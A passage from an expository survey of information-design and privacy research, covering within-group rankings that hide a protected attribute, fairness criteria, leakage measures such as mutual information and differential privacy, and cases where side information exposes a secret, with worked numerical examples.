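Some reorderings are still more useful to the employer than others. If the recommender reverses the ranking of group B, labels below 0.2 go to unqualified members of A and qualified members of B. Labels between 0.2 and 0.4 go to qualified members of both groups, and labels above 0.4 go to qualified members of A and unqualified members of B. The employer then learns whether a candidate is qualified in 20 percent of cases, compared with 60 percent under the ordinary ranking.

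The upside-down version still counts as unimprovable because Strack and Yang, in their theorem, measure information about the qualification and the group together. For example, a label below 0.2 rules out a qualified member of A, which may matter to someone. By contrast, He and colleagues count only information about the qualification, and by that measure the ordinary ranking is clearly better.

### When one signal is best for everyone

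Strack and Yang's second result concerns receivers who need only an estimate of the wanted fact, such as a bank that cares about the average amount a borrower will repay. The receiver's estimate after seeing a signal is the posterior mean, and a more informative signal spreads these means more widely. Strack and Yang prove that the ordinary ranking spreads them as widely as privacy allows. The other distributions of posterior means that a private signal can produce are exactly the mean-preserving contractions of the ranking's distribution, and so have the same average but less spread.

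A receiver who cannot tell the groups apart has to average over them. The ranking pairs the top of one group with the top of the other, and the bottom with the bottom, which makes the highest averages as high as possible and the lowest as low as possible. Any other order mixes high values with low ones and pulls the averages toward the middle.

For a yes-or-no fact, the probability of "yes" is a mean, so the ranking is the best private signal about such a fact for every receiver, whatever decision it faces. He and colleagues had already found this result in a paper first circulated in 2021, and they call the signal a *dominant recommendation*. They were surprised that such a signal exists, because Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of signals unranked. The result means that a single agency could assess applicants for all employers without asking how each employer plans to use the information.

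With three possible values, this no longer holds. Both papers use essentially the same example. Half of group A score 0 and half score 1, while half of group B score 1 and half score 2. The ranking combines A's zeros with B's ones, and A's ones with B's twos. The sender could instead put all the ones together and combine the zeros with the twos. Both signals hide the group completely.

An employer who has to estimate the score prefers the ranking. With it, the employer's best estimate is always off by 0.5, for a mean squared error of 0.25. With the other signal, the best estimate is exactly right half the time and off by 1 otherwise, for a mean squared error of 0.5. But an employer who needs someone with a score of exactly 1 prefers the second signal, because it always reveals whether the score is 1. Whatever the ranking shows, the probability that the score is 1 remains one half, the same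 as the employer's prior.

He and colleagues show that a continuum of signals lies between these two, and that nobody can improve any of them for all receivers at once. So with three or more values, a sender may have to know what the receiver is trying to do to choose the best private signal. But Strack and Yang show that the ranking remains optimal when a higher value always makes a higher action more attractive, as when a bank offers better terms to borrowers who are more likely to repay.

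### What equal treatment does not guarantee

In research on fair algorithms, the same independence requirement is called *statistical parity* and means that the distribution of recommendations or decisions must be the same in every group. An employer that sees only the rank meets this requirement automatically. If it hires everyone with a rank above 0.2, it hires 80 percent of each group, and with a cutoff of 0.6, it hires 40 percent of each.

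However, it treats equally qualified people differently. With the bar at 0.6, the employer hires every qualified member of B but only half the qualified members of A. Another fairness criterion, *separation*, prevents this by requiring the signal to be independent of the group, separately among qualified people and among unqualified people.

In the hiring example, no useful signal can satisfy both criteria. Suppose a qualified person gets a certain label with probability x and an unqualified person with probability y, whatever their group. Members of A then get the label with probability 0.8x + 0.2y, and members of B with probability 0.4x + 0.6y. These probabilities are equal only if x = y, and then the label reveals nothing about qualification.

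Parity also does not necessarily help the group that seems to need protection. Strack and Yang consider a seller who knows what each customer would pay but must offer both groups the same distribution of prices. Suppose the groups are equally large, half of one group would pay 8 and half 6, and half of the other would pay 7 and half 5. Without the constraint, the seller would charge everyone their full valuation. With it, the seller earns the most by ranking customers within each group by valuation and charging the upper half 7 and the lower half 5. Customers in the group with higher valuations now save 1 each, while those in the other group still pay their full valuation.

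### What the sender must know

The calculation with x and y also applies to a recommender that knows whether each applicant is qualified but not which group they belong to. It must treat all qualified people alike, so it cannot disclose anything useful without leaking something about the group. Adding noise to an honest report does not stop the leak until the report is pure noise. If the recommender reversed a quarter of its reports at random, "qualified" would still raise the probability of group A to 0.59. The recommender can inform the employer and hide the group only if its reports depend on group membership as well as qualification.

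*On Perfect Privacy* (2017) gives the general condition for a sender whose signal may depend only on the wanted fact. Each value of that fact has its own list of group probabilities. The sender can disclose something useful with exact privacy if and only if these lists are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted combination of the others. In the hiring example, the lists are (2/3, 1/3) for qualified people and (1/4, 3/4) for unqualified people. Neither is a multiple of the other, so a signal that depends only on qualification cannot be both useful and exactly private.

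With scores of 0, 1 and 2, the lists are (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1), and the middle one is the average of the other two. A sender who sees only the score can therefore announce whether it is 1 without revealing anything about the group. The ranking requires the sender to know the group, because it treats a score of 1 differently in A and B. A matching result in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017) implies that a sender without access to the protected variable can always disclose something useful if the wanted fact has more possible values than the protected variable.

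A sender that does not know the wanted fact for certain can form its best estimate and rank people within their group by that estimate. Strack and Yang propose regulating lenders this way. The lender may use any data and any algorithm to predict who will repay, but it must convert each prediction into a percentile within the applicant's protected group and base its decision on the percentile. The regulator can check compliance without access to the algorithm by comparing decisions across groups. If the law allows lenders to consider, say, credit history even though it is correlated with race, the lender computes the percentiles separately for each type of credit history.

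The one-person-at-a-time recipe also depends on accurate group rates. Suppose the recommender assumes that 40 percent of group B is qualified when the true figure is 50 percent. It will give "yes" to 50 percent of B and 40 percent of A, so an employer who knows the true figure will raise the probability of B to 5/9 on hearing "yes". Ranking everyone within their group avoids this error, because each group is then spread evenly across the scale, whatever its rate of qualification.

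### When nothing useful can be disclosed

Under the ranking, the employer remains unsure only about people whose rank falls between the two groups' cutoffs. The width of that band equals the difference between the groups' qualification rates, so the employer can tell whether someone is qualified in 1 − (0.8 − 0.4) = 60 percent of cases. If the rates were 0.9 and 0.1, this would fall to 20 percent. If everyone in A were qualified and nobody in B were, the ranking would reveal nothing about who is qualified.

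When the private state determines the fact the receiver wants to learn, any signal that is independent of the state is also independent of that fact, so it can't help the receiver learn it.

The reverse situation, where the wanted fact determines the protected variable, is less restrictive. Suppose the wanted fact is the number on a die and the protected variable is whether that number is odd. The sender can still announce which of the pairs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, or 5 and 6 contains the number. That narrows six possibilities to two and reveals nothing about whether the number is odd. Useful disclosure is impossible here if the wanted fact has only two values, because the protected variable then also determines the wanted fact.

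### Informing two receivers independently

Sometimes a signal must not reveal another receiver's signal. Kevin He and colleagues describe a platform that wants to inform two potential buyers about a product's value without letting the seller take all the benefit. If the buyers' signals are even slightly correlated, the seller can ask each buyer to report their signal, paying bonuses when the reports match and imposing penalties when they don't. It can set these payments so that honest buyers break even on average and liars lose money. Once the seller has learned both signals, it charges one buyer the product's full expected value. When the signals are independent, the seller can't use one buyer's report to check the other's, and the buyers keep some of the gains. The researchers call these independent signals "private private".

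The best pairs of independent signals have a geometric description when the state is binary. In the hiring example, one receiver might see only the group and another only the rank. We can represent the applicants as a unit square, with group A in the left half, group B in the right half, and rank increasing from bottom to top. Qualified applicants occupy the area above 0.2 on the left and above 0.6 on the right.

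The shaded share of each column is the first receiver's probability that the applicant is qualified, 0.8 or 0.4. The shaded share of each row is the second receiver's probability, which is 0, 1/2 or 1. A single boundary therefore determines both receivers' beliefs. If F(x) is how often the first receiver's belief is at most x, the corresponding function for the second receiver is

F̂(x) = 1 − F⁻¹(1 − x),

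where F⁻¹ is the inverse of F, suitably defined where F jumps or is flat. Distributions related in this way are *conjugates*. He and colleagues prove that, for two states and two independent signals, the sender cannot make either signal more informative without weakening the other or breaking their independence if and only if the two belief distributions are conjugates.

The condition shows when a sender could inform one receiver better without changing the other's signal. Suppose two states are equally likely, and each of two receivers independently ends up with a belief of 1/4 or 3/4. These distributions are not conjugates, so the sender could keep the first receiver's signal and reveal the state to the second receiver half the time and tell it nothing otherwise, which is better for any decision.

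Telling one receiver everything is also not always best. Suppose each receiver gains 1 by guessing the state correctly and loses 1 by guessing wrong. If the sender tells one receiver the state and the other nothing, their total expected gain is 1. The sender can raise this to about 1.17 by giving each receiver a signal that is "high" about 71 percent of the time. The two signals are independent of each other, and the state is 1 exactly when both are high. A receiver with a low signal then knows the state is 0, and one with a high signal guesses 1 and is right about 71 percent of the time.

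With three or more receivers, the best arrangements are harder to describe. For a binary state, He and colleagues show that each one corresponds to a shape in a higher-dimensional cube, where no other shape has the same projections onto the axes. Mathematicians have studied such shapes since the 1940s, partly because medical scanners have to reconstruct objects from projections, but classifying them in higher dimensions remains complicated.

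### A limited supply of information

Independence also limits how much information several signals can carry in total. The standard measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, which for a yes-or-no fact with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and is measured in bits. An applicant is qualified with probability 0.6, so the employer starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty. The *mutual information* between a signal and the fact is the average amount by which the signal reduces this uncertainty. It is 0.12 bits for the group and 0.57 bits for the rank.

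He and colleagues prove that the mutual information between each independent signal and the fact can never add up to more than the fact's entropy. A sender who didn't need to keep the signals independent could give every receiver the full 0.97 bits by telling each of them the truth. A hundred equally informative independent signals would each carry less than 0.01 bits. The same limit applies to independent votes in an election. If the voting rule treats everyone alike, the information that a single vote carries about the outcome must shrink at least as fast as the number of voters grows.

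The group and the rank together account for only 0.70 of the 0.97 bits. Some loss is unavoidable when a yes-or-no fact is divided between informative independent signals, which He and colleagues compare to cutting a pie with a blunt knife. Other facts, such as the number on the die, can be divided without loss. That number contains 2.58 bits, with 1 bit for whether it is odd and 1.58 bits for which pair it belongs to.

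In the hiring example, only someone who knows both the group and the rank can recover the missing 0.28 bits, because the two together determine the applicant's qualification. *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (Cheng, Kim and Tam, 2026) studies senders who exploit such combinations. The sender's message is independent of the state, but a receiver who combines it with a public message, and knows how the two are related, learns about the state. An outside observer sees both messages but does not know how they are related, so the protection depends partly on keeping that relationship secret.

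The receiver's behavior can reveal the secret. Martha Stewart attracted investigators' attention by selling all her ImClone shares shortly before bad news about the company became public. Cheng and colleagues therefore require that the public message alone could justify every action the receiver takes. In their model, the receiver prefers higher actions in higher states, and the observer does not know exactly how strongly. If the public message points clearly toward higher or lower states, the most informative signals that meet the requirement reveal at most whether the state lies above or below some cutoff.

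## What does hiding cost when some leakage is allowed?

A sender may prefer to reveal a little of its secret if hiding it completely would greatly limit what it can convey about something else. *Quadratic Privacy-Signaling Games and the MMSE Information Bottleneck Problem for Gaussian Sources* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2020) works out how much such a sender should reveal. The sender knows two correlated numbers, X and Y, and wants the receiver to know Y but not X. The receiver wants to know both. For example, a household may be happy to tell its electricity supplier how much power it uses, but the figures also reveal the residents' habits.

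X and Y follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution that both sides know. The sender computes a signal from the two numbers, and the receiver uses it to form the estimates X̂ and Ŷ. The sender tries to minimize

E(Y − Ŷ)² − δ E(X − X̂)²,

where E stands for the expected value and δ is the weight the sender puts on privacy. The receiver tries to minimize the sum of the two squared errors.

Suppose X and Y both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. Without a signal, the receiver estimates 0 for both and has an expected squared error of 1 on each. If the sender sends Y itself, the error on Y falls to 0 and the error on X falls to 0.75, because the receiver can estimate X as half of Y. To hide X completely, the sender can send X − 2Y, which is uncorrelated with X and therefore independent of it if X and Y are jointly normal. This signal carries the same information as Strack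 and Yang's ranking, which here is the percentile of Y among cases with the same X. It leaves the error on X at 1 and reduces the error on Y to 0.25.

At δ = 1, the sender finds these two signals equally good, since 0 − 0.75 = 0.25 − 1. A compromise beats both. If the sender sends X − 3.73Y, or any multiple of it, the errors are about 0.93 on X and 0.07 on Y, and the sender's total is −0.87 instead of −0.75. With variances of 1 and a covariance of c, the best signal is X − kY, where

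k = [1 + δ + √((1 + δ)² − 4δc²)] / (2δc).

For a covariance of 0.5, this gives:

| Privacy weight δ | Best signal | Error on X | Error on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Y | 0.750 | 0 |
| 0.1 | X − 21.5Y | 0.785 | 0.002 |
| 1 | X − 3.73Y | 0.933 | 0.067 |
| 10 | X − 2.15Y | 0.998 | 0.215 |
| Unlimited | X − 2Y | 1 | 0.250 |

The error on Y barely rises with the first reductions in leakage about X and rises most with the last ones. Going from the third row to the fifth removes the remaining 7 percent of leakage about X but nearly quadruples the error on Y. The error also depends on how closely X and Y are related. With variances of 1, hiding X completely leaves an error on Y equal to the square of the covariance, which is 0.09 for a covariance of 0.3 and 0.49 for 0.7.

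### Separating shared interests from opposed ones

To prove that no other signal does better, Kazıklı and colleagues rewrite X and Y in terms of two independent numbers, chosen so that the sender's objective has a separate term for each. In the example, these are

U = (3.73Y − X)/3.35 and V = (X − 0.27Y)/0.90.

Both have variance 1, and X = 0.26U + 0.97V, while Y = 0.97U + 0.26V. If u and v are the receiver's errors in estimating U and V, the squared error on Y minus the squared error on X is

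(0.97u + 0.26v)² − (0.26u + 0.97v)² = 0.87u² − 0.87v².

The terms in uv cancel. The sender therefore wants the receiver to know U as exactly as possible and to know nothing about V.

The sender can hide V completely and still reveal U exactly. If a signal reveals something about V, the sender can replace V in its formula with a random number drawn from the same distribution. The new signal is just as informative about U but reveals nothing about V, so the sender prefers it. The sender then has no reason to withhold information about U, so it sends U exactly, which is a multiple of X − 3.73Y. This argument covers every possible signal, including nonlinear and random ones.

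The same method works when X and Y are lists of numbers. The sender then reveals as many independent combinations as there are numbers in Y and hides as many as there are in X. If noise disturbs the signal in transit, or the sender has only a few possible messages, the signal conveys U less precisely but still reveals nothing about V.

*Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026) analyzes two extreme cases for states with finitely many values, and U and V are examples of them. A sender who can commit reveals everything if the two sides have identical payoffs, and nothing if one side's gain is the other's loss. Most problems with finitely many states do not divide neatly into these two cases, and the best rule may then have to be random. The prosecutor's rule, for example, labels an innocent defendant "guilty" with probability 3/7.

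### Why the sender does not need to commit

Unlike the department in the budget example, the sender in the Gaussian game would gain nothing from a binding promise to tell the truth. Suppose the receiver expects to be told U, so it uses the signal as its estimate of U and estimates V as 0. The sender cannot change the receiver's error on V, so it can only affect the term 0.87u², which is smallest when it sends the true U. The best rule for a sender who can commit is therefore also a Nash equilibrium.

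Without commitment, the sender would abandon either of the two simpler signals. If the receiver expected Y, the sender would do better by sending (2Y − X)/1.5, which would mislead the receiver about X and improve the sender's total from −0.75 to −1. If the receiver expected X − 2Y, it would not use the signal to estimate X. The sender could then leave X out and send −2Y, so that the receiver learned Y exactly. Once the receiver realized this, it would use the signal to estimate X as well.

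Commitment can still help the sender select an equilibrium. Babbling is also a Nash equilibrium here, and when Y contains several numbers, there are others in which the sender conveys only some of the combinations it could safely reveal. Kazıklı and colleagues show that both sides do best in the equilibrium where the sender conveys all of them, so a sender who can announce its rule will choose that one.

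The result depends on what the two sides disagree about. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the biased sender is tempted to exaggerate. Here the sender wants the receiver to estimate Y accurately, and they disagree only about how much the receiver should learn about X.

### What the sender gains from knowing the secret

The sender can remove X from its signal only if it knows X. Kazıklı and colleagues also study a sender who sees only X, the private number, and can inform the receiver about Y only through X. In the example, every reduction in the error on X reduces the error on Y by a quarter as much. The sender therefore reveals X completely if δ is below 0.25 and stays silent if δ is above it.

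When the sender sees only Y, each reduction in the error on Y reduces the error on X by a quarter as much, so the sender reveals Y completely if δ is below 4 and reveals nothing if δ is above 4.

A fixed limit on leakage can make it worth adding noise. Suppose the receiver's error on X must stay at 0.9 or more. A sender who sees only Y has to add noise until the receiver's error on Y reaches 0.6, but a sender who sees both X and Y can meet the same limit by sending X − 4.73Y, which leaves an error on Y of only 0.04.

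### A smart meter that sends one bit

Stavrou, Sarıtas and Skoglund (2021), in *Privacy Signaling Games with Binary Alphabets*, replace the two numbers with two yes-or-no facts and let the sender transmit a single bit. They have in mind a smart meter that should report electricity use without revealing whether anyone is at home. Their numerical example can describe such a household:

| | Low use | High use |
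|---|---|---|
| Nobody home | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Somebody home | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The meter's payoff is the information it conveys about electricity use, in bits, plus δ times the probability that the receiver guesses wrong about whether anyone is home. The receiver also wants to know about electricity use, but it wants to guess correctly. With no message, it would always guess "home" and be wrong 40 percent of the time. If the meter reports use honestly, the receiver guesses "home" when use is high and "away" when it is low, and is wrong 30 percent of the time.

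The honest report is not a Nash equilibrium. If the receiver guesses in this way, the meter can swap its two messages, so that "high" means low use, and the receiver will guess wrongly 70 percent of the time. The receiver would respond by swapping its guesses, the meter would swap its messages back, and so on. Stavrou and colleagues show that no pair of nonrandom strategies is stable in such cases. (Babbling is still an equilibrium, but they do not consider it.)

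This endless chase depends partly on the measure of information. Under that measure, a report that is always reversed is as informative as one that is always right, so the meter can swap its messages without doing worse. But in the Gaussian game, a reversed signal would ruin the receiver's estimate of Y.

A stable equilibrium does exist when electricity use is too weak a clue to change the receiver's best guess. For example, if somebody were home 90 percent of the time whether use was high or low, the receiver would always guess "home" and the meter could report use honestly. As in the Gaussian game, the meter's equilibrium rule is also the best rule it could commit to.

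With the probabilities in the table, a meter that can commit should still report honestly if δ is small. If δ is above about 4.7, it does better to protect the household by making the report less accurate. Stavrou and colleagues consider only rules that treat opposite cases symmetrically. The best such rule misreports electricity use in one seventh of the cases where somebody is home and use is high, and in one seventh of those where nobody is home and use is low. The receiver can then do no better than always guessing "home", but the report's information about electricity use falls from 1 bit to 0.53.

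The meter could keep more information without the symmetry requirement. It could report high use in a third of the cases where nobody is home and use is low, much as a lamp on a timer makes an empty house look occupied. This would protect the household equally well and keep 0.61 bits.

### How much is a small leak?

Even with the timer rule, the receiver learns something about whether anyone is home. A report of low use raises the probability that the house is empty from 0.4 to 0.5, and a report of high use lowers it to 1/3. The rule therefore leaks information if we measure leakage by changes in belief, even though the receiver guesses wrong as often as they would without the report.

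A signal can also leak information about X without reducing the squared error. In the Gaussian example, suppose the sender revealed the size of X but not its sign. The receiver might learn that X was either 2 or −2, but its best estimate would still be 0, and its expected squared error, averaged over all values of X, would still be 1. This can't happen with the linear signals in the Gaussian game, because they are jointly normal with X, and a jointly normal signal that doesn't reduce the error is independent of X.

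Engineers often measure leakage by the mutual information between the signal and the secret. *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014) justifies this measure by imagining an observer who assigns a probability to each possible secret and receives a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability assigned to the true one. On average, the signal reduces this penalty by exactly the mutual information. The paper also proves that for any other penalty that never exceeds L in size, the average reduction is at most 2√2 · L · √I, where I is the mutual information measured with natural logarithms. So a designer who does not know what an attacker wants can limit the attacker's average gain by limiting mutual information.

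In the *privacy funnel* problem, the sender sees the wanted fact but not the secret, and looks for the signal that leaks the least about the secret while conveying at least R bits about the wanted fact. The older *information bottleneck* does the reverse, compressing the observed data as much as possible while keeping a given amount of information about a related variable. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) analyzes the two together, with exact privacy as the case of zero leakage.

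The privacy funnel is hard to solve exactly, so Makhdoumi and colleagues use a shortcut that starts by publishing the wanted fact in full, then repeatedly merges whichever two labels reduce the leakage most, as long as at least R bits about the fact remain. In the earlier example, members of group A score 0 or 1 and members of group B score 1 or 2. Publishing the exact score conveys 1.5 bits about the score and leaks 0.5 bits about the group. Merging 0 and 2 into one label removes all the leakage and keeps 1 bit about the score. The shortcut works perfectly here, but in general it can miss the best signal.

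An average over many signals can hide a total loss of privacy in a few cases. Suppose the secret is the result of a fair coin flip, and the signal reveals it once in 100 times and is blank otherwise. A coin flip contains 1 bit, so the signal leaks 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 bits on average. If 10,000 people each relied on it to protect a secret, it would expose about 100 of them completely. A signal that always names a side, and is right 56 percent of the time, has the same mutual information but never exposes anyone:

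| Measure | Reveals the flip 1 time in 100 | Right 56 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.01 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Reduction in squared error | 1 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Chance of guessing the flip | 50.5 percent | 56 percent |
| Maximal leakage | 0.014 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Largest change in the odds | Unlimited | Factor of 1.27 |

Mutual information can also fall while the observer's guesses improve, as *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (2023) points out. If the first signal revealed the flip 2 times in 100, it would leak 0.02 bits, and the observer would guess correctly 51 percent of the time. Replacing it with the second signal would halve the mutual information but raise correct guesses to 56 percent.

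*Maximal leakage*, the fourth measure in the table, is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the signal can multiply an observer's chance of guessing the secret or anything that depends on it. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) shows that keeping maximal leakage small is a stricter requirement than keeping mutual information small. But maximal leakage is an average over signals, so it can be low even when a rare signal reveals the secret. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) argues that an average may not be good enough where privacy is critical, as in health care, and measures the leakage of each outcome separately.

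### Limits on every posterior

A stricter approach limits what the receiver may believe after any signal, however rare. Under *inferential privacy*, no signal may change the odds between any two values of the secret by more than a chosen factor, written e^ε. The signal that reveals the coin flip once in 100 times breaks every such limit, because the odds become infinite whenever it reveals the flip.

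*Differential privacy*, which Google, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have adopted, applies the same limit only to pairs of records that differ in one entry. Xu and Zhao (2025), in *Privacy Structure and Blackwell Frontier*, show how much more this allows. Suppose a record contains two yes-or-no entries, all four combinations are equally likely, and the limit is a factor of 2. A signal may then produce these probabilities:

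| | Second entry no | Second entry yes |
|---|---|---|
| First entry no | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| First entry yes | 2/9 | 4/9 |

Changing one entry changes the probability by a factor of 2, which is allowed, but the odds between the two opposite corners have changed by a factor of 4. Inferential privacy would forbid the larger change. With K entries, the odds between records that differ in all of them can change by up to the limit raised to the power K. For ten entries and a limit of 1.1, that is a factor of about 2.6.

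*Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010) proves that differential privacy implies a limit on mutual information, but that such a limit does not imply differential privacy. *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (2022), a review, reports that differential privacy does not guarantee low average or maximal leakage. Both findings can hold because the limit applies to a database of a given size, and small permitted leaks about many entries can add up to a large one. The review describes a stronger condition, *information privacy*, which restricts how far a signal may move the probability of any whole record from its prior. If the signal changes that probability by a factor of at most e^ε, maximal leakage is at most ε/ln 2 bits, however many entries the record has.

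### Making the most of permitted leakage

After choosing a limit, the sender still has to find the most useful signal within it. Xu and Zhao show that the sender can do this in two steps if the limit permits every garbled version of any signal it permits. The sender first releases the permitted information about the secret, then uses Strack and Yang's rankings to add information that is independent of the secret given what the first step revealed.

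In the example of the recommender who assesses applicants, 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B are qualified. With exact privacy, the employer could tell whether an applicant was qualified in 60 percent of cases. If some leakage is allowed, the employer's probability that an applicant belongs to A may, for example, move from 0.5 to anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

The recommender first divides the 1,000 applicants into two halves. One contains 300 qualified members of A and 200 qualified members of B. The other contains the remaining 200 members of A, half of them qualified, and 300 unqualified members of B. In the second step, it ranks people by group within each half. Everyone in the first half is qualified, so ranking adds nothing there. In the second half, it separates the upper and lower 50 percent of each group:

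| Label | Members of A | Members of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 300 qualified | 200 qualified | 0.6 |
| Unclear | 100 qualified | 150 unqualified | 0.4 |
| No | 100 unqualified | 150 unqualified | 0.4 |

The employer can now tell whether an applicant is qualified in 75 percent of cases. With the same payoffs as before, its average gain per applicant rises from 0.4 to 0.5, halfway to the 0.6 it would get from full information. No signal within the limit would give this employer more. The labels leak 0.03 bits about group membership on average, compared with 0.12 for an honest report of who is qualified.

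The benefit depends on how the recommender carries out the first step. It could have formed the halves by picking 300 members of A and 200 of B at random. The employer would learn just as much about group membership, but the gap between the groups' qualification rates would remain in each half. It could still identify who was qualified in only 60 percent of cases, and its gain would rise only to 0.44.

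Xu and Zhao require the first step to reveal no more about the wanted fact than the chosen leak makes necessary. In particular, two different labels must not lead to the same beliefs about the secret. Any unnecessary distinction would carry over into the final signal, because the second step can only add information. Starting from the least informative first steps lets the method reach every signal that nobody can improve on within the limit.

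They also describe the first step for two kinds of limit. If the limit applies to every posterior, the best signals always reach it, as in the example, where the probability of A is always 0.4 or 0.6. If the limit applies only to the receiver's expected value of the secret, such as someone's income, the most informative permitted signals narrow the secret down to at most two values. A regulator who restricted only what lenders could infer about expected income could therefore allow a signal that revealed a lot about actual incomes.

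For other kinds of limits, Xu and Zhao have no general way to find the first step. Even when the allowance is known, the sender has to find the best ranking for each possible first step and then compare the results, which takes a lot of computation. Under differential privacy, the number of possible first steps grows rapidly as the data become more complex.

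## What can expose a secret that each signal alone protects?

A privacy-preserving signal hides a secret from a receiver whose only information about the secret is the prior, the signaling rule and the signal itself. Real observers often know more. They may have a second signal that reveals the secret when combined with the first, learn a relevant fact later, or watch what the intended receiver does.

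### A secret in two halves

Suppose the secret is a single bit, 0 or 1. The sender tosses a fair coin to get a second bit, the key, and publishes the sum of the two, counting 1 + 1 as 0. Whatever the secret is, the sum is 0 half the time, so the sum alone reveals nothing about the secret. The key alone reveals nothing either, because it comes from a coin toss. But anyone who has both the sum and the key knows the secret, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ.

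Cryptographers call this a one-time pad. Shannon (1949), in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, defined a cipher as having *perfect secrecy* if intercepting an encrypted message does not change the probability an enemy assigns to any possible original. Shannon proved that this requires at least as many possible keys as messages. Using a key twice breaks the secrecy. If the sender adds the same key to two secret bits, an eavesdropper can add the two published sums to cancel the key and learn whether the secrets are equal. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, yet Shannon calculated that around 30 letters of intercepted English usually leave only one plausible message.

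The one-time pad assumes only that the enemy does not have the key. Shannon let the enemy know everything else about the system.

The second piece of information can be an ordinary fact related to the secret, rather than a random key. Suppose a medical test is right three quarters of the time, for sick and healthy patients alike. A doctor who knows both the result and the patient's true condition announces publicly whether the test was right. The announcement alone reveals nothing about the patient's health, because the test is right equally often for both groups. But anyone who has also seen the test result learns whether the patient is sick.

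Cavounidis, Furlan and Georgiadis-Harris (2025), in *Perfect Secrecy in the Wild*, worked out when this is possible. The sender knows the secret x and another fact y. It wants to publish a message that reveals x exactly to anyone who knows y, and reveals nothing about x to anyone else. It can do so if and only if, for every value of y,

Σ Pr(y | x) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all possible secrets. For a positive test result, the sum is 3/4 + 1/4 = 1, and it is the same for a negative one.

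To see why the condition is necessary, fix a value of y and list, for each secret, the messages that the sender might publish when that secret and y occur together. No message can be on two lists, because someone who saw it and knew y could not tell which of the two secrets was the true one. When the secret is x, the message comes from x's list whenever y occurs, so it comes from that list with probability at least Pr(y | x). Secrecy requires each message to have the same probability under every secret, so each list's total probability is also the same under every secret. Since the lists do not overlap, their probabilities add up to at most 1, and therefore so do the values of Pr(y | x) across all secrets x.

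To prove the converse, Cavounidis and colleagues use messages that each pair every secret with a different value of y. "The test was right" pairs sickness with a positive result and health with a negative one, and "the test was wrong" does the reverse. Whenever the condition holds, some mixture of such pairings reproduces the true frequencies. Shannon's result is the special case where y is a key independent of the secret. With n secrets and m equally likely keys, each sum is n/m, so there must be at least as many keys as secrets.

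The network operator's decoys fail the test. Decoys answer slowly half the time and real machines a quarter of the time, so the sum is 0.75 for a slow answer but 1.25 for a fast one. The operator therefore cannot publish a message that always tells a colleague who timed the answer which kind of machine it was, while telling outsiders nothing. But it can come close. Cheng and colleagues describe the best possible message when there are only two states, which here gives:

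| Message | Probability | After a fast answer | After a slow answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | Decoy | Real |
| B | 1/4 | Could be either | Does not occur |
| C | 1/2 | Real | Decoy |

Decoys and real machines produce each message equally often, so the message alone leaves the probability of a decoy at 0.2. The colleague, who combines the message with the time the machine took to answer, learns the machine's type in three quarters of cases. An intruder who has timed the same answer can do this too, so the message is safe only if outsiders cannot probe the machine themselves.

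### Buyers who give each other away

A signal about many people can be uninformative about each of them and still expose them all. *Privacy-Preserving Disclosure and Welfare* (Kuwahara and Mikami, 2026) considers a platform that knows how much each of several buyers would pay for a good that costs nothing to produce. The buyers' values are independent of one another. The platform publishes a signal that must be independent of each buyer's value taken alone, and the seller then chooses how to sell.

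Suppose two buyers have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without a signal, the seller does best to charge 0.5. It expects 0.25 from each buyer, and each buyer expects to gain 0.125. Now suppose the platform adds the two values and publishes only the part after the decimal point. If the values are 0.7 and 0.6, it publishes 0.3. Whatever the first buyer's value is, the second buyer's value makes every published number equally likely, so the signal reveals nothing about the first buyer. The same is true for the second buyer.

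The seller asks both buyers for their values. It subtracts the second buyer's reported value of 0.6 from 0.3, adds 1 because the result is negative, and charges the first buyer the resulting 0.7. In the same way, it charges the second buyer 0.6. Its expected revenue doubles from 0.5 to 1, and the buyers get no surplus.

A buyer's own report never affects the price that buyer faces, so the buyer gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth. If the second buyer reported 0.9, the first buyer's price would fall to 0.4, and if both reported 0.9, both would pay 0.4. Kuwahara and Mikami assume that buyers report truthfully when they have nothing to gain from lying, so their result does not cover buyers who collude.

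The platform can also use such a signal to help the buyers. It adds up keys instead of the buyers' values. Each key fits several possible values, and the platform chooses the keys so that a seller who recovers one does best to charge the lowest value that fits it, at which everyone buys. In the example, the buyers' total expected gain rises to 0.5, twice what they would get without a signal, while the seller still earns 0.5. More generally, the platform can achieve any division in which the buyers do not lose on average, the seller earns at least what it would without a signal, and the total does not exceed the gains from trade. These are the same divisions it could achieve without a privacy constraint.

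The constraint fails to protect the buyers because it only limits what the signal reveals to someone who knows none of their values, while the seller learns all the other buyers' values before setting each price. If the seller could not use the other buyers' reports, the signal would be worthless to the seller. A stricter constraint would also protect the buyers by requiring that the signal reveal nothing about a buyer's value even to someone who knows all the others. But when the values are independent, such a signal must be independent of the whole list of values, so the seller would learn nothing from it.

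### What the employer finds out later

Ranking job applicants within their own group hides their group from an employer who knows only the rank. But an employer who hires people will also find out whether they can do the job. In the example, everyone with a middle rank is either a qualified member of group A or an unqualified member of group B, so the employer can then tell a middle-ranked person's group for certain.

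Without the rank, the same knowledge would reveal much less:

| What the employer knows | Probability of group A |
|---|---|
| Qualified | 2/3 |
| Qualified, with a middle rank | 1 |
| Qualified, with a top rank | 1/2 |
| Unqualified | 1/4 |
| Unqualified, with a middle rank | 0 |
| Unqualified, with a bottom rank | 1/2 |

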